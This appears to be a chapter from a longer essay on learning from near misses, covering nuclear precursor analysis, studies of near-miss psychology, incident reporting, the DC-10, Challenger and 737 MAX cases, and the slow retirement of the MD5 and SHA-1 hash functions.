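The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures how close a near miss came to an accident. In 1978 a review committee advised it to analyze *precursors*, events that could be the first steps of an accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor core.

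The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. American nuclear plants have to report certain events, and a contractor screens the reports and discards about 85% of them. For each remaining report, an analyst starts with a computer model of the combinations of failures that could damage that plant's core. The analyst changes the model to match what happened, for example by marking a pump as broken, and considers whether the crew could have repaired it or worked around it. If something disturbed the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, the model gives the *conditional core damage probability*, the probability that an event like this one ends in core damage. If equipment was merely out of order for a while, the analyst calculates how much that raised the probability of core damage during that time.

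An event that scores at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) is normally a precursor. The NRC calls an event "important" at one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and "significant" at one in 1,000 (10⁻³), and it includes significant events in reports to Congress. The threshold can be higher for events that shut the reactor down. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off outside power to some of its safety equipment. The event scored 6 in a million but was not a precursor, because such an event at Waterford must score above 18 in a million, the plant's score for a lasting loss of its normal means of removing heat.

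The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts looked closely at 24 of them and found nine precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth. There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. Only counting near misses would give each of those two the same weight as any other.

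The scores for the 1970s are much higher. In March 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama was using a candle to check a wall for air leaks and set fire to the plant's cables. That fire scored 40%. At Rancho Seco in California, in March 1978, faulty instruments led operators to believe that a steam generator still had enough water when it was boiling dry, and the event scored 30%. The scores of all the significant precursors from 1974 to 1978 add up to about 0.9, so on average events like these would produce nearly one damaged core. That figure is rough, and the fire and Rancho Seco account for most of it. But the industry could reasonably have regarded its clean record at the end of 1978 as partly luck.

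Nobody had these scores at the time. They also depend on the models, which for decades left out many dangers from outside the plant. Analysts began considering earthquakes in all faulty-equipment cases only in 2018, and high winds in 2020. Most of the models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. An organization with a new technology usually has no such model and would have to guess which failures could lead to others.

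### Davis-Besse, 1977

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve that supplied water to a steam generator. With less heat leaving the reactor, its coolant grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose until a relief valve opened. The relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open, so coolant kept escaping after the pressure had dropped. The core was undamaged, but according to the introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by shift supervisor Mike Derivan, the event started almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.

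Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes what happened inside the company. On 1 November 1977 Joe Kelly, an engineer, circulated a polite memo suggesting that the company tell its customers about the event. Frank Walters, who worked in the department responsible for operator training and procedures, replied that the operators had done the right thing and that everything had come out all right. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the head of emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo. The Kemeny Commission (1979), the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island, had Walters's letter and Dunn's memos among its exhibits when it questioned the company's staff in July 1979.

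Devanney is critical of Walters and may not be fair to him. If the summary is accurate, though, Walters treated the outcome as evidence that the operators had acted correctly. In the table's terms, he counted the event as "no disaster". On 28 March 1979, thirteen months after Dunn's memo, Three Mile Island lost the water supply to its steam generators, a relief valve stuck open, and this time the core was damaged.

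The precursor program later gave the 1977 event a score of one in a thousand, tied with three others for the lowest among that year's eight significant precursors. Another event at Davis-Besse that December, when a test found both emergency feedwater pumps out of order, scored thirty times as high. A regulator who ranked the year's events by score would have put the one that most resembled Three Mile Island near the bottom. The score measures how close one plant came to an accident on one day, not how many other plants have the same valve or how many other crews would respond the same way. Kelly's suggestion was about those other plants, and it didn't depend on how close Davis-Besse had come.

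### How people read near misses

Walters responded much as people do in experiments. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Ratings were similar for the success and the near miss, and both differed significantly from ratings for the failure. Only chance separates a near miss from a failure, so the participants were largely rating the manager's luck.

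Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one computer exercise with payoffs, students chose a vehicle's operations each day and could look up estimates of the likely damage to its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley's screenshots show that everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Across this set of studies, people who had near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

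People who were readier to take a risk after a near miss may have updated as a Bayesian would and decided that failure was less likely. Dillon and Tinsley examined this explanation and concluded that people felt less at risk but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore put the chance of failure at 2% both before and after a near miss, and still be readier to go ahead afterwards. If so, asking staff for a new estimate may not reveal the change. Comparing the estimate with a threshold written down beforehand might help more, though these experiments did not test that.

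The same researchers, with Matthew Cronin, later studied hurricanes. ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes an experiment in which about 100 people imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane zone and decided whether to insure it against flooding. Some heard nothing about earlier storms, while others heard about a near miss the year before or several in recent years. Those who knew of a near miss bought less insurance, and some bought none. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that this was true of both members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. A second experiment found the same pattern in decisions about whether to evacuate.

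How people respond to a near miss depends heavily on whether they see it as a disaster that did not occur or as one that almost happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, compared these interpretations among participants with varying expertise in three settings: evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions.

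This second effect may only cancel the first. Sandman reads the team's research as showing that people who hear how lucky they were take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. A later experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) fits that reading. People who knew of a near miss without damage took fewer precautions against a hurricane than either people who knew of none or people who knew of one with obvious bad effects. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general but did not change their willingness to take risks.

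For a hurricane, returning to the starting point may be about right. Most people already know that hurricanes are dangerous, and a storm that turned away last year is little help in predicting where the next one will go. The company in the example, however, doesn't know whether its system is fragile, so its near miss should triple its estimate of the danger. If its managers react as the participants did, even a vivid account of how close they came may leave them less worried than they should be.

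### From experiments to organizations

The basic effect has appeared in several experiments, with different hazards and with both experts and laypeople. Sandman calls the research "unequivocal", but he cites only this one team. Replications by the same team with similar methods are weaker evidence than independent replications would be.

Evidence from real storms is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* discusses a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Forecasters expected the first, Bertha, to hit South Carolina, but it struck North Carolina. Dow and Cutter looked for signs that this had made people in South Carolina less willing to evacuate when the second, Fran, approached, and found none. This doesn't directly contradict the experiments, since a family that evacuates for nothing has had a false alarm as well as a near miss.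 But it is a reason not to assume that people facing a real storm will react the way participants did to a written scenario.

A participant in a scenario experiment usually makes one decision alone, about a danger the experimenter has already described. In an organization, somebody first has to notice the near miss and tell the right person, who may have a schedule to keep. Colleagues may correct one person's false sense of security or share it. If they share it for long enough, the result may be what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance. A scenario experiment can show that a bias exists in individuals, but not how often it determines what an organization does.

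Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, which is designed for counts of events and compares each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines do not distort the result. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

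This is consistent with the experiments, and it comes from companies making real decisions. Two of the three researchers also ran the experiments, so the support is not fully independent. The regression also cannot show whether managers overlooked the less dramatic events or examined them and found less to fix.

### Getting people to report

An organization can't learn from a near miss that nobody reports. In the company's log, an unreported near miss looks like an uneventful run, so the estimated chance of fragility falls to 18% when it should rise to 71%.

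On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which cannot discipline them and removes their names before sharing its findings. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can discipline them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

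Fear is still a common reason that hospital staff don't report incidents. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, finds that nurses worry about their reputation, their income and legal action. Radiation oncology, the use of radiation to treat cancer, has had a national reporting system since 2014. ASTRO, the field's professional society, describes the system as "nonpunitive" in *Patient Safety Awareness Week*. A typical near miss in this field is a wrongly planned dose that a physicist catches before treatment.

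A promise not to punish people may not be enough if they don't believe it. Gaskell's *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes a study led by Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School. Her team surveyed 78 staff in one hospital's radiation oncology department, 61% of those they approached. Staff answered questions about *psychological safety*, the shared belief that it is safe to speak up, and then said how willing they would be to report each of five imaginary events, ranging from routine care to an error that harmed the patient.

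Psychological safety was most strongly linked to willingness to report the events closest to harm. Greater psychological safety went with 1.96 times the odds of being more willing to report the harmful error (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.23). The odds ratio was 1.6 both for a near miss that "almost happened" (1.07 to 2.37) and for an error that somebody caught by luck. The researchers found no significant relationship for an event that "could have happened". A frightened workforce may therefore be most likely to keep quiet about the most informative near misses.

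Staff were also more willing to report a near miss if they thought of it as a failure. Yet the researchers in Gaskell advise leaders to present near misses as good catches, because people won't report failures they expect to be associated with. The finding and the advice are compatible if the leader treats the event as a failure of the system and the report as a success for the person who made it. This is harder when that person also made the error.

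The survey covers one department and measures what people said they would do. The same is true of much of this research. A related study, *Missing the near miss* (Kundu, Jung, Valle and colleagues, 2021), also used imaginary cases, in which a patient with a pacemaker was having radiation treatment. Evidence that psychological safety makes patients safer is mixed. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a systematic review, found a significant relationship in five of nine studies, but all five results needed qualification. In one, psychiatric units with less psychological safety reported using restraints more often, but units with more of it made more use of seclusion, which is supposed to be a last resort.

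A count of near-miss reports depends on both how much goes wrong and how willing people are to admit it. If a hospital's reports double in a year, its wards may have become more dangerous, or its nurses may be less afraid to report. A manager who rewards departments for having few reports will get fewer reports whether or not the departments become safer. Managers can partly check the reports by comparing them with something that staff don't control, such as equipment logs or an outside inspection. For example, the NRC's count for 2024 included a failed emergency generator at Waterford that was added through an inspection, without the usual event report from the plant.

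## Why did engineers who had the evidence fail to stop?

Reports of a danger are useful only if someone acts on them. Engineers had described the danger in writing before a DC-10 airliner crashed near Paris in 1974, before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, and before a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2019. Official inquiries later reconstructed who had known what, and when.

### The DC-10 cargo door

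The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outward, so only its latches kept the air pressure inside from pushing it open. After the latches closed, a ground worker pulled a handle that slid locking pins into place and shut a small vent. If the latches had not closed properly, the handle should have jammed, and the open vent should have kept the aircraft from pressurizing.

On 12 June 1972 in Detroit, a man closing a cargo door on American Airlines Flight 96 could not get the handle down, so he pushed it with his knee. The door's vent looked crooked, and he showed it to a mechanic, who cleared the aircraft to leave. Near Windsor, Ontario, at about 11,750 feet, the door blew out and the cabin floor above it partly collapsed, cutting or jamming cables that controlled the tail and one engine. The pilots landed without a working rudder. All 67 people on board survived, eleven with minor injuries.

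The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to fix anything. Its investigators learned that about 120 pounds of force would close the door handle with the pins out of place, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973). On 6 July 1972 the board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can give orders, require a lock that nobody could force, and vents in the cabin floor to keep the floor from collapsing if a door came off. The FAA's head, John Shaffer, replied the next day that airlines were already checking the doors and would modify them, and that complete venting might not be feasible.

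FAA staff had drafted an airworthiness directive, a public order that grounds any aircraft whose owner misses the deadline. According to the FAA's account, the agency never released it. Shaffer had agreed by telephone with a McDonnell Douglas executive to leave the fix to the manufacturer, whose service bulletins airlines were free to ignore. In a documentary excerpted on *Air Safety*, a 1976 episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he defended the agreement: "We knew what the problem was, we knew how to fix it".

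The repairs would have been much the same with or without an order, so the main added drawback of an order was bad publicity for McDonnell Douglas. *DC-10 Case* points out that the publicity would have helped Lockheed, which was selling a rival aircraft, and that the FAA then had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. If the FAA gave weight to McDonnell Douglas's sales, it was requiring more evidence before it acted, for a reason that had nothing to do with passengers' safety.

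About two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate wrote a memo to his superiors at Convair, the subcontractor for the doors, where he was an engineer. He thought it inevitable that DC-10 cargo doors would come open over the next twenty years, and added, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane". Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that Convair's management did not pass the warning on because they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew about the problems. McDonnell Douglas did know about some of them. A cargo hatch had blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, and airlines had sent in more than a hundred reports of doors that were hard to close. But those reports were much weaker evidence than an engineer's forecast that aircraft would be lost.

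On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door at about the same height after leaving Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The French investigation agency, BEA, attributes the different outcomes to the load on the floor above the cargo door. Nobody was sitting there on the Windsor flight in 1972, but the Turkish aircraft had rows of passengers there, and its collapsing floor cut the cables that the American crew had been able to use.

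The FAA issued its order within four days. The amended order, which appears in FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975), required airlines to carry out a service bulletin before further flight. The bulletin was dated 19 June 1972, so the repair had been available since the week after Windsor.

The FAA doubts that an earlier order would have saved the Turkish aircraft, because McDonnell Douglas's records wrongly showed that the company had already fitted a plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. That doubt is reasonable for the lock, but the NTSB's other recommendation would have protected passengers even if the door was badly locked. In 1975 the FAA required stronger or better vented floors on all wide-body airliners. The French commission of inquiry recommended that regulators use binding orders whenever safety could be at serious risk, whatever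 the financial consequences.

### Challenger, the night before

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep the burning gas inside. From December 1982, NASA classed the seal as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The coldest launch so far took place in January 1985, with the O-rings at about 53°F. Afterward, engineers found jet-black grease between the two rings of two joints, which meant that hot gas had got past the first ring.

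That July, after worse damage in another joint, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which formally bars flights until someone resolves the problem or waives the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

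On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch the next morning. This alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, and at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time they began presenting their evidence to NASA in a teleconference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature at any previous launch.

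George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that under such a rule NASA might have to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Then Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke up.

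Half an hour later Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about rough seas in the booster recovery area. He didn't mention the O-rings because he considered that question settled at his own level. Challenger took off the next morning. A joint in its right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening the burden of proof reversed. Lund later told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. He knew only that colder was "away from goodness". That uncertainty would normally have kept the shuttle on the ground, but now it let the launch go ahead. Mason's group did discuss tests in which a badly cut O-ring had still sealed,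 but nobody had produced evidence that the joint was safe at 26°F.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, thought 40°F was a better limit than 53°F. He understood that the booster was rated for 40°F to 90°F, and though he could see why NASA disputed 53°F, he couldn't see how it could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because so much propellant would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold. A written limit might have kept the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch, if NASA and Thiokol had agreed beforehand which temperature it referred to.

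### The flights left off the chart

NASA's best argument that night was that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Because there was damage at both ends of the temperature range, NASA questioned whether temperature mattered.

The comparison left out the flights with no damage, which were needed to see the effect of temperature. The Rogers Commission later pointed out that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints below 65°F, but on only three of about twenty warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than one in 200. Somebody could have calculated this by hand during the caucus. A University of Waterloo statistics handout now uses the teleconference to show students what can happen when they judge a trend from part of the data.

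In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalyzed the 23 earlier launches with usable data. They fitted a logistic regression, which shows how the odds of damage change with temperature, and then estimated how often damage would lead to disaster. At 31°F, the temperature at launch, they put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more. Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut it to about 2%.

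By the action-threshold formula, a delay that removes 11 percentage points of risk is worth up to 11% of the combined value of a shuttle and seven lives. NASA had already postponed the launch that day because of crosswinds, so it was evidently willing to accept a delay.

The 13% is a rough figure, because it depends on extending a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight and the three statisticians already knew the outcome. Still, Thiokol's files held most of the data Boisjoly needed to answer NASA's question. Mulloy's 24 successful flights were much weaker evidence than they sounded. By the rule of three, they were compatible with a failure rate of about 12% even in warm weather, and none had been as cold as the launch he was defending.

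### Did the managers gamble?

One explanation is that NASA's managers knew the joint was dangerous and took a chance because they were behind schedule. The Rogers Commission came close to this view. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission found that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Much of the later argument has been about whether they knew or only should have known.

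The sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision* on the tenth anniversary of the accident (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She had expected to find managers breaking rules under pressure, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. Even the waivers, which look damning to outsiders, were a normal NASA procedure for recording that someone had reviewed a problem and judged the risk acceptable.

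Diane Vaughan's explanation is the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, on the second shuttle flight in 1981, engineers studied the damage, decided that the ring had plenty of margin left and recommended flying again. The next time they found damage, it was within their experience. When the damage got worse, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design, under which there should have been none. Each step had a technical argument behind it, and Thiokol's engineers made many of those arguments themselves.

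Vaughan added that the work was divided among so many offices that few people saw the whole pattern. Engineers were also used to settling arguments with numbers, so Boisjoly's description of the grease had little influence.

On her account, the managers did not knowingly take a bad risk. The Rogers Commission gives her some support. It found that testimony, and letters written at the time, showed that Marshall's booster managers believed they had ample margin to fly with damaged O-rings. The letters are stronger evidence than the testimony, because everyone who testified after the accident had a reason to say they had thought it was safe.

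Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, objected that Vaughan had put too much weight on culture and too little on power, since managers who wanted to launch had overruled engineers who did not. He seems right about the evening before the launch. Normalization explains well why NASA flew with damaged O-rings for years, but on 27 January the engineers had stopped accepting the risk. When they said so, NASA asked them for a proof that it had never required before. It is also hard to explain as mere habit Mulloy's decision to call Aldrich about the boosters' parachutes and leave out a two-hour argument about whether the boosters would work.

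Normalized deviance, like near misses, is easier to spot in hindsight. Calling a tolerated fault "normalized deviance" is useful as a warning only if people can tell it apart from a reasonable engineering judgment. The record suggests a partial test, which is to ask what the original standard was and whether there is any evidence for relaxing it besides the lack of failures so far. NASA had some such evidence, including tests on O-rings that engineers had deliberately cut, but very little for cold weather.

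NASA could have solved the problem by replacing the managers if they were gambling. But if Vaughan is mostly right, honest and competent replacements would gradually have come to accept the same risks. The remedy then has to be a check that doesn't change with the managers' judgment, such as a limit written down early or a reviewer from outside.

### The 737 MAX, between two crashes

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots if a sensor showed the aircraft climbing too steeply. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not give the FAA this result, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan" (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination'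 of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*), but this finding comes from an internal Boeing email.

Boeing also had a financial stake in the claim that the MAX flew like the older 737. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch between the two.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS software on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. By early December it had also estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged, which The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives as 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737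 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* quotes a defense that new pilot procedures followed by a software update "were the appropriate actions".

The figure of fifteen crashes is a weaker case for grounding than it sounds, because it covered about 4,800 aircraft flying for thirty years or more, or one crash every two or three years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service at the time, so at the same rate per aircraft, the chance of another crash within six months was only 1% or 2%, even before allowing for the new instructions to pilots. Given that risk and the billions of dollars that grounding the fleet would cost, the decision to keep flying was at least arguable.

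At the estimated rate, a fleet that small would be expected to have one MCAS crash in several decades, but the MAX had one in its second year of service. The Lion Air crash, which had prompted the estimate, was either extraordinarily bad luck or a sign that the estimate was far too low. Reviewers from the National Academies later criticized the FAA's method for relying on subjective judgments where it should have used data.

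Officials treated the first 737 MAX crash as bad luck. On 14 February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's leaders that it was a "one off" and blamed the pilots. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another MCAS failure, killing all 157 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA did so on 13 March, after most other regulators.

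Under the FAA's own procedures, as the National Academies describe them, staff begin with a quick review, and if they find an urgent danger, the agency acts at once and completes the analysis later. The November order to pilots was one such action. It was easy to carry out, but it relied on pilots recognizing the fault and responding in time, an assumption that Boeing's simulator test had contradicted six years earlier.

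### Two quick groundings

The FAA has acted much faster after less harm. On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in an empty Boeing 787 parked at Boston. On 16 January another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery overheated. The two Japanese airlines that flew the 787 stopped using it that day. The FAA grounded the American 787s the same evening, although nobody had died and the cause of the battery failures was still unknown. Other regulators followed, which grounded all 50 of the aircraft then in service.

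Boeing had estimated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries did so before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of this would have been about one in 20,000, so the FAA could be nearly certain that the estimate was wrong, even without knowing why. The same comparison was possible after the Lion Air crash, but it would have been less conclusive with only one event.

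The 787s were grounded for about three months. In April the FAA approved a redesigned battery inside a steel box that could contain a fire, although investigators still did not know what had started the fires. No one can know whether the grounding prevented a crash or was an expensive false alarm.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The two seats beside the hole happened to be empty, and everyone survived. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel until airlines had inspected them. Mechanics found loose bolts on several of them, and the aircraft began returning to service three weeks later. The NTSB concluded that the bolts meant to hold the Alaska panel in place were missing.

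### What differed

| Case | Warning | Was a fix already under way? | Time until a grounding or binding order to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | Door lost near Windsor, nobody killed | Yes | Nearly 21 months, after 346 more deaths |
| Challenger | Gas past the O-rings in the cold, nobody killed | Yes | 12 months, after 7 deaths |
| 737 MAX | Lion Air crash, 189 killed | Yes | 4½ months, after 157 more deaths |
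| 787 | Battery fire at Boston, nobody killed | No | 9 days |
| 737 MAX 9 | Panel lost near Portland, nobody killed | No | 1 day |

Visibility may help a warning prompt action, but it doesn't fully explain why the last two warnings were handled differently. Passengers filmed the hole in the Alaska aircraft, while the damage to Challenger's O-rings was grease and soot inside a used booster. But the Windsor DC-10 landed with a missing door and a collapsed floor, and the Lion Air MAX crashed. Neither event got the model grounded.

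Having a fix under way seems, if anything, to have delayed the decision to stop flying. Shaffer knew how to repair the door, Thiokol and Marshall engineers had been testing the O-rings since 1985, and Boeing was rewriting MCAS. In each case people could feel that they were dealing with the problem, and they kept flying in the meantime. With the 787 there was no repair to wait for, so the choice was between grounding the aircraft and doing nothing. A fix that is six months away doesn't reduce the risk during those six months, so the organization still has to decide separately whether to contain the danger until then.

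The disruption caused by stopping mattered too. Airlines could inspect a MAX 9 panel in hours, while the original MAX needed new software and stayed on the ground for twenty months in the United States. That difference alone would justify grounding the MAX 9 somewhat faster. But disruption does little to excuse the DC-10 decision or the Challenger launch. The FAA could have ordered the DC-10 repairs without grounding the fleet for long, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day.

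In all four airliner cases the FAA had the legal power to act, so a lack of authority cannot explain its delays. Lack of authority was a bigger problem at NASA. The engineers who wanted to stop the launch could not, and William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of them opposed it. Thiokol had something close to a veto, because Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice, but its managers gave that up during the caucus.

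The two slow airliner cases also had a person to blame. A baggage handler had forced the Windsor door with his knee, and the Lion Air pilots had failed to control their aircraft. Chuck Miller, the NTSB's former head of aviation safety, complained on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that people were still looking for someone to blame for the DC-10 crash when the error "was designed into the system". Blaming an individual makes an event look like a one-off, because the next handler or pilot might do better. Nobody could blame a pilot for a burning battery or a missing bolt, so attention turned immediately to the other aircraft with the same parts.

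Memory of an earlier disaster probably helped in 2024. The FAA had been one of the last regulators to ground the MAX in 2019, and Congress had spent much of the next two years asking why. But the lessons regulators take from a disaster can be narrow. After the Paris crash, the FAA rewrote its standards for new doors and ordered changes to the DC-10, but it did not review the cargo doors already flying on other types of airliner. A door came open on a Pan Am 747 in 1987. The FAA began its review only after February 1989, when a United Airlines 747 lost its cargo door after leaving Honolulu and nine passengers were swept out.

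## When does a published attack change security practice?

Computer security has a long record of organizations deciding whether to act on demonstrated attacks, because researchers try to break systems and publish what they find. Two of the best-documented cases concern *hash functions*.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one comma in a contract produces a completely different fingerprint. There are far more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a *collision*, and with a good hash function nobody can find one.

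Collisions are dangerous because digital signatures cover only the fingerprint. If an attacker can write a fair contract and a fraudulent one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the fair one is equally valid on the fraudulent one. Secure websites also rely on digital signatures. A company called a certificate authority signs a certificate, which is a file that confirms a site's identity, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust.

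### MD5, 1996 to 2012

The cryptographer Ron Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin, a German cryptographer, found a collision in its central component, though not in the whole function, and recommended against using MD5 in new signature products. That November RSA Laboratories, part of a company that Rivest had co-founded, said that existing signatures were not at risk but that new applications should not depend on MD5 to resist collisions.

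By the action-threshold formula, it was sensible to avoid MD5 in new products before replacing it in existing ones. Choosing a different hash function for a new product costs very little, while replacing one in products already sold is expensive. But nobody set a date or a condition for that replacement, and MD5 stayed in wide use.

In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented collisions in the full MD5 hash function. By 2007, other researchers had made two certificates in different names with the same MD5 hash, but some certificate authorities still signed with MD5.

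In December 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and five colleagues forged a certificate authority certificate, using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for the computation. They explained in *MD5 considered harmful today* that it would have let them impersonate any secure website, and they gave it an expiry date in 2004 so that nobody could misuse it. Of the 30,000 website certificates they had collected, about 9,000 used MD5, and one brand, VeriSign's RapidSSL, had issued 97% of those.

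VeriSign stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates the same day. It could switch quickly because browsers already accepted SHA-1, a newer hash function, so compatibility can't explain much of the four-year delay. The change probably hadn't become urgent, because there was no deadline and no known victims.

CERT/CC called MD5 "cryptographically broken and unsuitable for further use". Microsoft, however, advised customers that the demonstration did not significantly increase their risk, because the researchers had not published the details needed to repeat it.

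In May 2012 security companies identified Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mostly in the Middle East. It could pass itself off as a Windows update by using a Microsoft signature forged with an MD5 collision. One of Microsoft's licensing services had still been signing certificates with MD5. Stevens analyzed the forgery and found that Flame's makers had used a variant of the attack that no academic had published. Withholding the details in 2008 may have stopped less capable attackers, but Flame's makers had worked out their own method.

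### SHA-1, 2005 to 2030

In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a way to find SHA-1 collisions about 2,000 times faster than by trial and error, though it still needed more computing than anyone was likely to use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US government's cryptographic standards, already planned to replace SHA-1 by 2010. NIST later gave agencies until the end of 2013 to stop using SHA-1 to create digital signatures.

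Websites had little reason to replace their SHA-1 certificates early. Doing so made a site hardly any safer, because a forger could still impersonate it with a SHA-1 certificate as long as browsers accepted them. The site would also lose visitors whose old phones could not read the new certificates. Only the browser makers could remove the danger, by rejecting all SHA-1 certificates.

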